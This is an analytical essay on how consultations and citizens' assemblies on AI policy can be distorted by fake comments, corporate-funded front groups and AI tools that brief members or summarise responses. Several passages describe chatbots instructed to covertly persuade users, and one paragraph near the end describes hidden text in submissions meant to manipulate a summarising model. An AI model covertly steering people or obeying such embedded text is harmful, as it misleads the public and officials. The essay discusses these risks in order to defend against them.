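Duplicate detection compares the wording of comments. A common method breaks each text into overlapping sequences of, for example, five words, then scores two texts by dividing the number of sequences they share by the number that appear in either. A 200-word letter has 196 such sequences. If a supporter changes one word in the middle, five sequences change, and the score is still 191 out of 201, or 95%. If AI rewrites the whole letter, the score may fall close to zero. Software that compares meaning can still group the rewritten letters, but it will also group letters from unconnected people who happen to agree. Duplicate detection can therefore help readers sort comments,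 but it cannot show whether the commenters are real people.

Officials can send a confirmation link to the email address given with each comment and count the comment only if someone clicks the link. The message also alerts people whose names someone else has used, often within minutes. Suppose 20,000 comments arrive, 5,000 of them filed under other people's names but with those people's real email addresses. If 70% of the genuine senders click the link and none of the victims do, 10,500 comments remain. The check removes all 5,000 false comments, but also 4,500 genuine ones. Officials should keep unconfirmed comments on file and read them for their arguments, but leave them out of any total.

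| Check | Form letters and AI-drafted letters from real supporters | Real names without consent | Invented people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate detection | Groups form letters, misses most rewritten ones | Finds only repeated wording | Finds only repeated wording |
| Confirmation message | Accepts those who click | Stops them if the address belongs to the person named | Proves only that someone controls the address |
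| Identity check | Accepts those willing to complete it | Stops most | Stops most |
| Follow-up of a random sample | Confirms consent | Estimates how common they are | Estimates how common they are |
| AI detection | Flags honest users of AI | Misses text a person wrote | Misses text a person wrote |

Some US agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have written, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). As the last row shows, this screening would penalise someone who used AI to overcome a disability but miss a human-written letter submitted under 1.4 million stolen names. California's SB 1159 lets agencies use screening tools but protects people who use AI for their own comments, unless they send far more than an ordinary person would.

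Identity checks are the most effective barrier, but they are also the hardest to justify for every comment. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, told California legislators that the law on local public meetings lets people comment under an alias. It also said that officials could not reliably tell human comments from automated ones without intruding on the people who sent them. A voluntary check by an independent body would avoid most of this difficulty, as it would in an open forum.

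### Weighing reasons and counting heads

If officials judged comments only by their reasons, a million fake comments would carry no more weight than one. Some people who helped prepare the 2021 guidance argued for this approach, saying that rulemaking is not a vote and that mass comments only add work. Others replied that mass comments reveal public values and help an agency predict whether people will comply with a rule. An essay from the Center for Progressive Reform also argues that agencies should take the preferences expressed in these comments more seriously. Campaign groups feared that officials would use the fakes as an excuse to ignore everyone. Free Press' *Pro-Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public* records their objection that a draft of the guidance might still treat genuine mass comments as a disruption.

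Officials should decide questions of fact and law on the reasons given. The Bay Area regulator, for instance, could judge whether its rule needed more economic study without knowing whether 85 people or 85,000 had asked for one. How many people hold a view is relevant to questions of values, such as how much risk from AI the public will accept in return for cheaper services. But even when every comment is genuine, the estimate should come from a random sample rather than an open consultation.

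Judging comments only by their reasons, and not by how many people sent them, favours those who can afford experts. This is a particular problem for AI policy, since developers hold much of the evidence about their own systems and employ people to write polished submissions. AI drafting tools can help residents make their case, but they can also support a weak argument with convincing references that are wrong. Officials should check the references behind any argument that could change their decision, and treat a first-hand account, such as a benefit claimant's description of an automated refusal, as evidence even if it cites nothing. They can then publish a list of the distinct arguments they received, with an answer to each. If software compiles the list, a person should compare it with a random selection of the original comments, because software can easily miss an argument that only one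 person made.

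## Organisations that speak for the public while a company pays

A consultation response can come from a real organisation and cite accurate references, yet mislead officials who do not know who paid for it. People tend to trust a parents' group or a patients' charity more than a company because they assume such groups have no money at stake. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) quotes a Monsanto executive on the company's funding of groups that would defend its weedkiller Roundup. The executive wrote that the key would be "keeping Monsanto in the background", because people would find the information less credible if they connected it with the company.

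A front group appears independent, but an interested party secretly funds or directs it. Its name usually suggests a membership of parents, patients or small firms. Its staff ask established organisations to endorse a few aims that hardly anyone would oppose, without mentioning the funder. Each endorsement makes the next one easier to get. With enough endorsements, the group can claim to speak for parents in general, although no parents set it up or chose its positions.

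A front group can enter a deliberation at several points. If an organiser reserves a "parents" seat on the advisory group that vets the briefing, and a front group fills it, the funder may end up editing the briefing. A front group can also take a witness slot meant for a critic, so that members hear the company's case twice. In an open consultation, officials who sort responses by type will probably file the front group's response under civil society.

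Genuine charities can cause the same confusion. When AT&T wanted to merge with T-Mobile, the US telecoms regulator received supportive letters from a homeless shelter in Louisiana, an employment agency in Michigan for people with special needs, and GLAAD, a gay rights group. According to research that Bertrand and colleagues cite, AT&T's foundation had given money to all three, and none of them mentioned it. GLAAD's president and six board members resigned after the endorsement drew press coverage. AT&T had not created these organisations, so they were not front groups, but the regulator still needed to know about the funding.

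### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

In 2026, child-safety groups in California learned that OpenAI was funding a coalition that had asked for their support. The case involved a ballot and legislative campaign, not a deliberative forum. The San Francisco Standard broke the story, and the details of the outreach below come from other outlets' accounts of it.

- October 2025: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on children's use of chatbots. Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group, had co-sponsored it, and lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies had opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Common Sense Media and OpenAI then proposed rival ballot measures.
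- 8 January 2026: Three OpenAI lawyers formed the coalition as a political committee, according to a blog post by the software company Mysterium VPN.
- 9 January: Common Sense Media (2026) and OpenAI publicly announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote it.
- 22 January: An OpenAI executive signed a state filing, OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), in which the committee's name includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI".
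- February: Emails to child-safety groups described the measure as "sponsored by Common Sense" and left out OpenAI. After meeting opponents, the backers put the ballot measure on hold and turned to the legislature.
- March: The coalition asked groups to endorse a list of policy priorities, and launched publicly on 17 March with a website that did not name OpenAI. The same day EPIC (2026), a privacy group, announced a joint letter urging OpenAI to withdraw the ballot measure completely, partly because it would limit families' ability to sue.
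- 1 April: The Standard reported that OpenAI was the coalition's only funder. At least two groups had left after finding out. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily* adds that OpenAI had not answered its request for comment by the time it published.
- 1 June: OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) said that advocacy groups should be honest about whom they represent and avoid astroturfing. OpenAI promised to make its own case "in our own name".
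- 28 August: OpenAI wrote to Newsom in support of SB 1119, a bill that built on the ballot measure. Newsom signed it on 10 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

Some of the coverage overstated the secrecy. Wilkins's article is headlined *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding Their Work*, but the money went to the coalition, not to the groups the coalition approached. OpenAI had also announced its partnership with Common Sense Media at the start and named itself in the filing.

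But few charity directors search campaign finance records before answering an email about child safety. Even people who knew of OpenAI's involvement could misunderstand it. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* relays a local television report that OpenAI was "joining forces with" the coalition, as if the coalition were independent of the company. One unnamed non-profit leader told the Standard, "I don't want to say they're outright lying", but called the emails "pretty misleading". That is fair, since to the groups that received them the coalition was a front group, though not a well-hidden one. Some groups left when they learned who the funder was, and Josh Golin of the non-profit Fairplay declined to join after discovering OpenAI's role.

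OpenAI's June statement mainly distances the company from Leading the Future, a political group that OpenAI's president supports personally, and does not mention the coalition. In it, OpenAI also says that it has given nothing to super PACs, committees that spend money on elections for public office. That assurance does not cover committees that promote a ballot measure or a bill. The August letter, however, was the kind of open advocacy that OpenAI had promised in the statement.

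Critics of the ballot measure had some success. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), a staff analysis from July, records that Common Sense Media and OpenAI halted the measure after criticism from child-safety and civil society groups. The version of the bill the committee analysed let families sue if a child suffered actual harm.

The organiser of an assembly on children and AI could easily have made the same mistake as the groups that signed up. The coalition had a suitable name and real endorsers, and nothing on its website indicated who funded it. The state filing named the funder because California requires political committees to include their sponsors in their names. No such rule covers an assembly's witnesses unless the organiser writes one. Assembly members are also less likely than professional advocates to notice a problem. The Californian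 groups knew one another and could exchange information, whereas members drawn by lot may never have heard of any of the organisations giving evidence.

Legislators can have similar trouble. The synopsis of the July analysis lists who supported and opposed SB 1119 without saying who funds them. It reports, for example, that American Innovators Network feared disproportionate costs for start-ups. A legislator would want to know whether start-ups fund the network.

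### What happens to a charity's comments after a donation

Bertrand and colleagues looked for a wider pattern of money affecting what charities tell officials, because a few exposed cases cannot show how often this happens. They studied US federal rulemaking, in which agencies must invite and consider comments on most proposed rules. They identified 981,232 comments from organisations between 2003 and 2016, then used tax records to find grants from the charitable foundations of large American companies. Their sample included 11,002 non-profits that had received such a grant at some point and commented on at least one rule.

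Bertrand and colleagues compared each pair of company and charity with the same pair in other years. Comparing funded charities with unfunded ones would prove little, because a drug company's foundation tends to support health charities, and both the company and the charities comment on health rules.

In an average year, 0.175% of all possible company-charity pairs commented on the same rule. A donation from the company to the charity in that year or the year before was associated with an increase of 0.133 percentage points, or 76% of the average. The base is very low, so this large relative increase amounts to about one extra pair in 750. The increase was 46% after also adjusting for how active each company and each charity was in each year. With this adjustment, donations made the year after the comments had no such association. This makes it less likely that the association arose only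 because the company and the charity had grown closer around that time.

Bertrand and colleagues then measured how similar the comments were. They represented each comment as a list of numbers based on its words, giving rare words more weight, and calculated the angle between the two lists. After a recent donation, a pair's comments were more similar than usual by 6.1% of a standard deviation, which would move a pair of average similarity from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 13%. A comparison that did not hold the pair constant gave a smaller but more precise estimate of 4.7%.

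Similar words can express opposite opinions, so the researchers also compared how negative the charity's and the donor's comments were. Donations had no clear effect on how closely the two matched in tone. Charities were therefore probably not using a donor's vocabulary to argue against it, but the result does not show that they moved closer to the donor's position.

Agencies seemed to pay more attention to a company when a charity it had recently funded also commented. In these cases, the discussion of comments that an agency publishes with each final rule was closer to the company's own comment by 16% of a standard deviation, and agencies that name commenters cited the company 33% more often. These results barely changed after accounting for the company's spending on lobbying the agency. But an agency may discuss a comment at length in order to reject it, so more attention does not necessarily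 mean the company succeeded.

#### Buying an opinion or paying for a stamp

Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. Charities may change what they say in return for money, or, when a relevant rule comes up, companies may give to charities that already agree with them. The data cannot show which is more common, and some individual cases support each explanation.

The Florida conference of the NAACP, a civil rights group, received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light. The conference filed comments copied word for word from the company's lobbying material, and its director later said it had needed to support the utilities' position to get the money. In 2010, Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, which helps low-income families get housing and credit. The next year, the bank and the institute both objected to a mortgage rule that they thought would require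 too large a down payment. But the institute might well have objected without the grant, because large down payments exclude the people it serves.

Even if no charity changes its mind, selective funding can mislead officials. Suppose five charities agree with a developer about an AI rule and five disagree, and each has a one in five chance of being able to afford a response. Officials can expect to hear from one charity on each side. If the developer pays for all five that agree with it, officials can expect to hear from five on its side and still only one on the other.

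The data end in 2016 and exclude gifts that companies or their executives made directly rather than through a foundation, which AI developers may prefer. Still, the link between donations and shared comments was stronger for rules that attracted many comments and in industries that a few firms dominate, and both conditions apply to frontier AI. Most corporate giving probably has nothing to do with policy, however. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimated that 6.3% of it may be politically motivated.

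### The case for funded allies

Excluding every group that takes company money would shut out some of the people an AI forum most needs to hear. A small charity for disabled people, for example, may have no other money to study a technical proposal. The remaining groups would tend to have large memberships or wealthy philanthropic backers, and philanthropists also have views about AI.

An alliance with a company can also be a sensible choice. Common Sense Media had fought OpenAI over the vetoed bill, then wrote the joint measure and gained OpenAI's support and money. OpenAI's Chris Lehane told KQED that the company was attracted by Common Sense Media's credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents. Such a bargain is acceptable if the people asked to trust the result know about it.

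Grantees also sometimes defy their donors. The NAACP's St Louis branch criticised coal to the US Environmental Protection Agency although Peabody Coal had often given it money. Peabody then stopped giving. Other grantees could see that the branch had lost a donor by speaking out, so an organiser should ask about money a group hopes to receive as well as money it already has.

### A disclosure rule and three invented witnesses

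Every organisation that wants an advisory seat, a witness slot or a place in a count of responses should declare the following for the past three years:

- Direct funders: anyone who provided at least 5% of its income or paid for its work on the subject, and how much they gave.
- Parent organisations: whoever owns or finances those funders, traced back to a named person, a public body, a listed company or a large number of small donors.
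- Recent donations: any gift from a person or company with a financial interest in the outcome, however small, including money promised or applied for.

Bertrand and colleagues found an effect in the year of the comment and the year before, so three years is long enough to cover it. OpenAI's Californian filing illustrates why the rule includes parent organisations. OpenAI OpCo, LLC signed the filing. Its main owner was OpenAI Global, LLC, whose members included Microsoft. A reader who saw only the signatory's name would not have learned of Microsoft's stake.

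The rule should apply even when a donor has announced a gift. In November 2026, OpenAI pledged $2 million to a scientific research network in *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*. A researcher paid by the network might later address an assembly on chatbots and name only the network as a funder. Members are unlikely to have read OpenAI's website, so the programme should name OpenAI too.

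The table applies the rule to an imaginary assembly on whether chatbots should have to pass an outside safety test before children may use them.

| Invented witness | What the rule reveals | What the organiser should do |
|---|---|---|
| Parents for Better Chatbots, founded six months ago | An AI developer provides all its income | Give the parents' seat to someone else and invite the developer to speak in its own name |
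| Deaf Youth Network, 20 years old with 4,000 members | The same developer gave 2% of its income eight months ago, for captioning software | Keep the witness and print the gift in the programme |
| Classrooms First, which wants compulsory tests | A foundation provides 80% of its income, and the foundation's founder owns a company that sells safety tests | Keep the witness, print the founder's interest and add a supporter of testing who has other funding |

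A rule that covers only direct funders would reveal only the first witness's conflict of interest, because the Deaf Youth Network's gift is below the 5% threshold and Classrooms First receives no money from any company. The organiser should also ask the network for a dated statement of its position from before the gift. Members will have less reason to suspect that the gift influenced the network if it already opposed compulsory testing, and they can ask why if it changed its position a month after the gift arrived.

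The rule should not force small donors to reveal their politics, and some larger donors also need protection. A former employee of an AI company who funds its critics may fear retaliation. An independent body could keep that person's name private, as it would for participants in an open forum.

The rule must also cover requests for endorsements, where disclosure failed in California. Anyone who asks other organisations to support a submission should name the funder in the first message. To check, the organiser can phone two or three endorsers and ask who they thought was paying.

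## AI tools that guide discussion and summarise responses

An organiser who checks every witness's funding may still use a language model (software that generates text) whose maker has a stake in the outcome to write the briefing, the minutes or the final summary. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Citizens' Assemblies* (McKinney, 2024) maps eleven possible uses of AI in assemblies, including translation, answering members' questions, facilitation and drafting consensus statements. Governments also use AI to sort consultation responses. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Cohere all sell models that can do this work, and all four would have to obey the rules that a forum on AI might recommend.

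### Chatbots that brief members

To set up a briefing chatbot, the organiser picks a model, writes standing instructions for it (the system prompt) and usually supplies documents for it to draw on. The chatbot then answers questions that members type. A poor choice of documents can slant the answers, just as it can slant a printed booklet. The system prompt adds a new risk, because a line such as "stress the economic benefits" could affect every answer without members seeing it. Since each member gets different answers, there is no single text for a critic to check unless the organiser keeps a log.

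Experiments suggest that an AI tool's training and instructions could affect how strongly it sways participants. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting made it up to 27% more persuasive. The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims. About 81% of these claims scored above 50 on a 100-point accuracy scale, a lenient threshold. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

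An organiser can't count on a critic to undo the effect of a slanted chatbot. AI changes more minds in text conversations than expert human persuaders do, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

In everyday use, however, discreet persuasion by a chatbot seems to have a tiny effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 American voters a custom-built chatbot (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026). For one group, they instructed it to argue discreetly against the user's view of universal basic income whenever a natural opening arose. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation, held with another group at the end, moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical ballot, the effects would be about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The discreet chatbot had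 few chances to persuade, and 40% of its users never discussed basic income with it.

This is much less reassuring for assemblies, where members come to discuss one subject and the organiser may tell them to ask the chatbot about it. In another test, closer to that situation, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a favourable or a balanced account of it. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, enough to take an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. More than half of the effect remained three weeks later.

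Even a chatbot with no instruction to persuade can change opinions. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each chatted with one of six models. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals and the rest discussed travel. About 44% of the policy group said the conversation had changed their views. Average opinions tended to move in the same direction as in earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals. But Democrats and Republicans moved closer together only in the polls, perhaps because people don't meet opponents in a private chat. Organisers should therefore not replace group discussion with chatbots.

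*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. One version of the disclosure showed participants the chatbot's exact instructions before they began. An assembly could do the same by showing members the system prompt on the first screen.

### Has a company steered its chatbot?

These experiments measure what a chatbot can do when researchers write its instructions, but they don't show that any company has steered its users. The best-known episode is from May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed quickly because the insertions were so clumsy, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. The episode showed that one change could alter what a chatbot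 told a great many people, but not that steering users was xAI's policy.

Hewitt and colleagues provide a little evidence on AI policy itself. Of their 65 proposals, 34 came from Meta's 2023 forum on how chatbots should behave, and one of the six models was Meta's. They found no robust differences between the models' effects on opinion. This counts against a strong slant unique to one company, but comparing the models could not reveal a slant that all six shared.

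Nobody has published evidence that an AI company steered a model to influence an assembly or consultation on AI. A company's stake in AI policy is a good reason to check its model's output, but anyone accusing it of steering the model would need to produce the model's instructions, internal documents or a measured difference in the answers.

### Moderating a group and drafting its statement

Stanford's online deliberation platform, which hosted Meta's forums, runs small video discussions without a human facilitator. The software queues speakers, limits each turn, invites quiet participants to speak and moves the group through its agenda. It can divide time more evenly than a tired person would. But whoever sets its rules decides how long a complicated objection may take and what counts as abusive or off topic. McKinney cites Nardine Alnemr's objection that automated facilitators cannot justify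 their behaviour and that experts may impose them on participants. Participants should at least be able to ask for a person to step in.

If the software also transcribes the discussion, transcription errors can carry over into the summary. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues found that five commercial speech recognition systems got 35% of words wrong for Black American speakers and 19% for white speakers. Systems have improved since then, but organisers should still test them on participants' accents.

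Researchers have also used AI to draft statements that a group can accept. In October 2024 a team at Google DeepMind published an experiment with the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion. One model drafted several group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The software chose the statement with the best predicted support, then revised it after members criticised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, but the mediators were other participants, not professionals.

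This procedure could bias the result at several points. The first model might never draft the option a minority wants, and the second might predict that minority's rankings badly. Choosing the most acceptable statement also favours vague ones. A group split between banning and licensing a type of AI could easily agree that companies should "act responsibly", which would benefit a company that opposed both measures.

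Since then, related tools have moved into public use. In early 2025 about 7,900 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, cast more than a million votes on one another's ideas for the area's future, and software from Google's Jigsaw unit summarised the results. The subject was local planning, in which Google had no obvious stake. The plans for AI policy are more ambitious. Landemore credits Michiel Bakker, one of the Habermas Machine's developers, with first suggesting, in March 2026, that AI models could draft a global constitution for AI.

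Landemore also warns that a draft written by AI models could make one narrow set of values look like common ground. The Economist compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries, and found some of the models more secular or more individualist than any society surveyed. Landemore suggests having several models debate the text, which would leave a record of the positions they abandoned.

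### Britain's Consult tool

Consult is a British government tool for analysing consultation responses. DSIT's *Consult*, a public record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) dated May 2025, names OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model and describes the steps:

1. The software adds background to each question, typically from a summary of the consultation's aims.
2. It classifies each response as for or against the proposal.
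3. It extracts topics from batches of responses and merges similar ones.
4. It rewords the topics neutrally.
5. It assigns topics to every response.

Officials can add, edit or remove topics before the last step.

The first step can bring the sponsor's view of the issue into the analysis, because the sponsor normally writes the summary of aims. Merging "ban it" and "pause it" into "concerns about speed" can erase an important distinction. Neutral wording can also hide opposition. If "licences must be compulsory" becomes "licensing", a chart of topics no longer shows what people wanted.

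The evaluations use F1, a score that is 1 when the tool and a person assign the same topics to a response, and lower when the tool misses topics or wrongly adds them. If the tool assigns topics A and B and a person assigns A, B and C, the score is 0.8. The Department for Transport has built a similar tool, CAT, on Google's Gemini models. The table compares the published scores for both tools.

| Tool and test | Responses | AI against people | People against people |
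|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, cosmetic procedures in Scotland | About 2,000 | 0.76 | Not measured |
| Consult, review of the water industry | Over 50,000 | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Consult, disability benefits | 70,738 for the AI, 17,000 for people | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| CAT, blind test | 9,100 | 0.75 | No comparable score |
| CAT, live consultations | 720 | 0.93 | No comparable score |

In Scotland, reviewers made no changes to 60% of responses, according to *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025). The scores for the benefits consultation come from *Consult Evaluation* (2025) by the Incubator for AI, the government team that built Consult. Both CAT scores come from the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025).

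These scores are good, but some of the claims based on them are too strong. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult agreed with human experts on the water review 83% of the time, while two groups of experts agreed with each other 55% of the time. However, the 83% figure includes agreement with either group, which is an easier test. The F1 scores show a much smaller advantage.

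In the benefits evaluation, the 125 reviewers saw Consult's answer before giving their own and took a median of 19 seconds to review each response. People in a hurry tend to accept what is already on the screen. The Department for Transport's results are consistent with this: CAT scored 0.75 when people had coded the responses independently and 0.93 when they had corrected its work. The two tests used different questions, so the effect of seeing the tool's answer first may not explain the whole gap, but the score from independent coding is the safer guide to CAT's accuracy.

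Uncommon views are at greater risk of being missed. CAT found only 124 of the 165 themes that human analysts had identified, although in practice officials review its list and the tool also searches separately for rare themes. The Incubator for AI left out any theme found in fewer than 5% of responses to a question when it tested whether Consult ranked themes in the right order. In a consultation with 100,000 responses, almost 5,000 people could hold a view that the test left out.

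Both teams also looked for bias related to respondents' personal characteristics, such as disability, and found none. These checks would not show whether a tool recognised support for the government's plan more reliably than opposition to it.

Officials are reducing the human checks. In May 2025 the UK government announced that it would soon use its AI tool Consult on major consultations, with officials still reviewing the themes but not manually reviewing every response. According to the UK government's *Consult* (2026), demand for the tool exceeds capacity and a full rollout across government will follow in 2027.

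The government made an exception for its consultation on copyright and AI. DSIT's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) records a commitment to have people read and analyse every response without AI, and about 80 officials did so. Hersey's *Sifting replies to UK consultation on AI and copyright* (2025) reported that officials had doubted whether AI was appropriate for the job. They were right to be careful, because a tool running on OpenAI's model would have summarised a dispute to which OpenAI was a party.

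### Canada's consultation on its AI strategy

In October 2025 Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department, gave the public 30 days to answer 26 questions about a new AI strategy. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) reports more than 64,600 responses from over 11,300 participants. ISED analysed the responses with survey software and four language models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Staff checked the work at several stages, and ISED claims "at least a 90% success rate" in categorising responses. Some of the report's text comes directly from the models' output.

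All four companies had an interest in the strategy, which covered regulation, public purchasing and support for Canadian AI firms. Cohere's chief AI officer also sat on the task force that advised the minister. ISED disclosed these facts, and nothing suggests that any company influenced the analysis. But all four companies shared this interest, so using tools from four companies instead of one could not remove it.

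In *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, Attard-Frost criticised ISED for not publishing its prompts, classification criteria or checking procedures, and argued that the summary created a "false consensus". Outsiders cannot tell what the 90% measures, or whether it was equally high for supporters and critics of rapid adoption.

The charge of false consensus is only partly fair. The report states that stakeholders were divided between optimism and scepticism. Its section on expanding Canadian AI companies says that "skepticism runs deep" and that many respondents warned of a bubble. The conclusion, however, says "Opinion was clear" that these companies need support such as mentorship and procurement programmes, and reduces the scepticism to a phrase about preferring sustainable growth to hype. An editor who compared the two passages would have caught the change, whether a model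 or an official wrote that sentence.

ISED's categories also shaped the summary, which follows eight themes that the government chose before the consultation. None of them is the environment. The technology news site BetaKit searched the released responses for keywords, and its article *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* reports that environmental harms came up in 27% of entries and productivity in 21%. Productivity fitted under the government's heading on AI adoption, while environmental concerns were scattered across several sections. BetaKit also found that economic benefits and harms came up almost equally often, at 35.6% and 34.6%. A keyword search is crude, since a response that dismisses ethical worries also contains the word "ethical", but this one provides figures that the official summary left out.

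The government also used AI to summarise the 32 task force papers. Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, compared the papers with the government's summary and found that it had softened warnings about slow decisions and played down a dispute about how quickly to regulate. Geist, a law professor, also used AI to summarise the papers, so the comparison is between two AI-assisted summaries. But the government published every paper, so readers can check the findings.

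### The case for machine summaries

Human analysts are slower and also make mistakes. In an early test of Consult, two policy advisers each coded 600 responses and made procedural errors, such as skipping a response or putting a label in the wrong place, in 29 of the 1,200. They chose the same themes only 62% of the time. The Department for Transport notes that analysts sometimes read only a sample of a large consultation, whereas software can process every response. It estimates that CAT saves 50–70% of the time and cost of a medium-sized consultation.

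Speed matters to the public too, because a summary can't influence a decision that ministers have already made. An official who likes a policy may also read criticism of it uncharitably. One official who used Consult in Scotland thought it "takes away the bias", according to TechForge's *AI tool speeds up government feedback* (2025), but that claim goes too far.

Machine errors are more dangerous than human errors in one respect, because a single model may make the same mistake when reading every response, while eighty officials will make different mistakes that partly cancel out. A department that uses AI should therefore spend some of the money it saves on looking for errors that favour one side.

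### Auditing a summary

Suppose that, of 10,000 responses to a consultation on AI, 1,000 ask for compulsory safety tests and another 1,000 oppose them. An AI tool that summarises the responses finds 90% of the requests but only 70% of the objections, perhaps because supporters used a campaign's standard phrases while opponents told stories about their businesses. The published summary then shows 900 responses in favour and 700 opposed, so an even split looks like a clear lead for the supporters. The tool has still found 1,600 of the 2,000 statements, and that overall rate of 80% could seem acceptable.

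To detect the problem, the auditor has people code responses by hand without seeing the tool's answers. They must draw these responses at random from the whole consultation. If they checked only those that the tool had already labelled, they would never see the ones it missed. Once they have 400 responses of each kind, they compare their labels with the tool's:

| View | Coded by hand | Found by the tool | Share found | Standard error |
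|---|---|---|---|---|
| For compulsory tests | 400 | 360 | 90% | 1.5 points |
| Against compulsory tests | 400 | 280 | 70% | 2.3 points |

The standard error measures how far the result is likely to vary by chance. It equals √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share found and n is the number coded, and is about two percentage points for each view. The gap of 20 points has a standard error of 2.7, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 15 to 25 points, and chance is not a plausible explanation. The auditor can also correct the totals by dividing each by the share found, and both 900/0.9 and 700/0.7 give 1,000. This correction works only if the tool rarely credits people with views they did not express, which the auditor should also check.

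Each view appears in a tenth of the responses, so the coders would need to read about 4,000 to find 400 of each. Reviewers using CAT took between one and five hours per 100 responses, which suggests a total of 40 to 200 hours. A smaller audit of 1,000 responses would find about 100 of each view and still detect a gap this large, with an interval from about 9 to 31 points. The larger sample is justified when the two totals are close or the decision is important.

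### Which safeguards to buy

| Safeguard | What it can catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Several models from different makers | Errors peculiar to one model | The models may share a bias, and their makers an interest |
| Published prompts and categories | Slanted instructions, missing or merged topics | Does not show how accurately the model applied them |
| Blind human coding | Lower accuracy for one side | Rare views need a large sample |
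| Release of the raw responses | Selective or softened conclusions | May expose respondents' identities |
| Members' approval of the wording | Conclusions that members do not hold | Tired members may approve almost anything |

For a consultation, blind coding and release of the responses bring the most benefit for the effort, because they let others check the result whichever model produced it. Publishing the prompts takes almost no effort and should be routine. Using several models is less useful than it sounds. CAT assigns a theme only if most of its model runs agree, which reduces random errors, but all the models come from Google and may share the same errors.

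Attard-Frost points out that Canada removed names from the responses it released but left in details of jobs and employers that could identify people. Before people respond, an organiser should tell them that it will publish their answers. It should remove identifying details before publication and let approved researchers see the full text under a confidentiality agreement.

People can also try to manipulate the software from outside, by including text in a submission that is meant to influence the summarising model rather than persuade an official. Michael Rovatsos, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, warned in the TechForge article that people could manipulate tools like Consult. The organiser should configure the software to treat submissions only as material to analyse. Staff who code a random sample by hand should look out for such text, but still consider the respondent's genuine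 arguments.

Assembly members can catch a bad summary themselves. They should see the draft early enough to change it, next to the notes or comments each sentence is based on, and vote on each sentence separately.

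## What happens to the recommendations

Once members have approved their report, they go home and the sponsor decides what to do with it. An interested party that failed to influence the forum can now try to influence a few officials instead, out of the members' sight.

Suppose an assembly recommends that AI companies must pay for an outside safety test before releasing a powerful model, and that the government should fund more safety research. The ministry could fund the research and ignore the tests. It could change "must" to "should", or order a three-year pilot while companies keep releasing models. A company could lobby for any of these outcomes. It could also try to convince the public that the assembly was unrepresentative, so that ministers could drop the whole report with little political damage.

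A government can do any of these things without having been captured. Elected ministers are entitled to reject advice, and some recommendations are unworkable. CAST's *Using citizens’ assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), a briefing from a British research centre, reports that national climate assemblies seem to have had limited influence, perhaps because their recommendations are hard to fit into policy processes. An auditor therefore needs to find out who asked for each change and whether the government admits making it.

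### France's promise "without filter"

In October 2019, 150 French people chosen by lot began working out how to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. President Emmanuel Macron had announced this Citizens' Convention for Climate after the "yellow vest" protests, which a rise in fuel taxes had helped to trigger. He promised that, "without filter", he would submit its proposals to parliament or a referendum, or enact them directly by regulation.

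The Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat delivered 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron rejected three: a tax on dividends, a lower motorway speed limit and a change to the preamble of the constitution. He said he would pass on the other 146 without filter, which the convention took to mean that nobody would reword or adapt them. A Socialist deputy, quoted in the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de la convention citoyenne pour le climat*, took him to be offering an unfiltered discussion of the proposals, which commits a government to much less.

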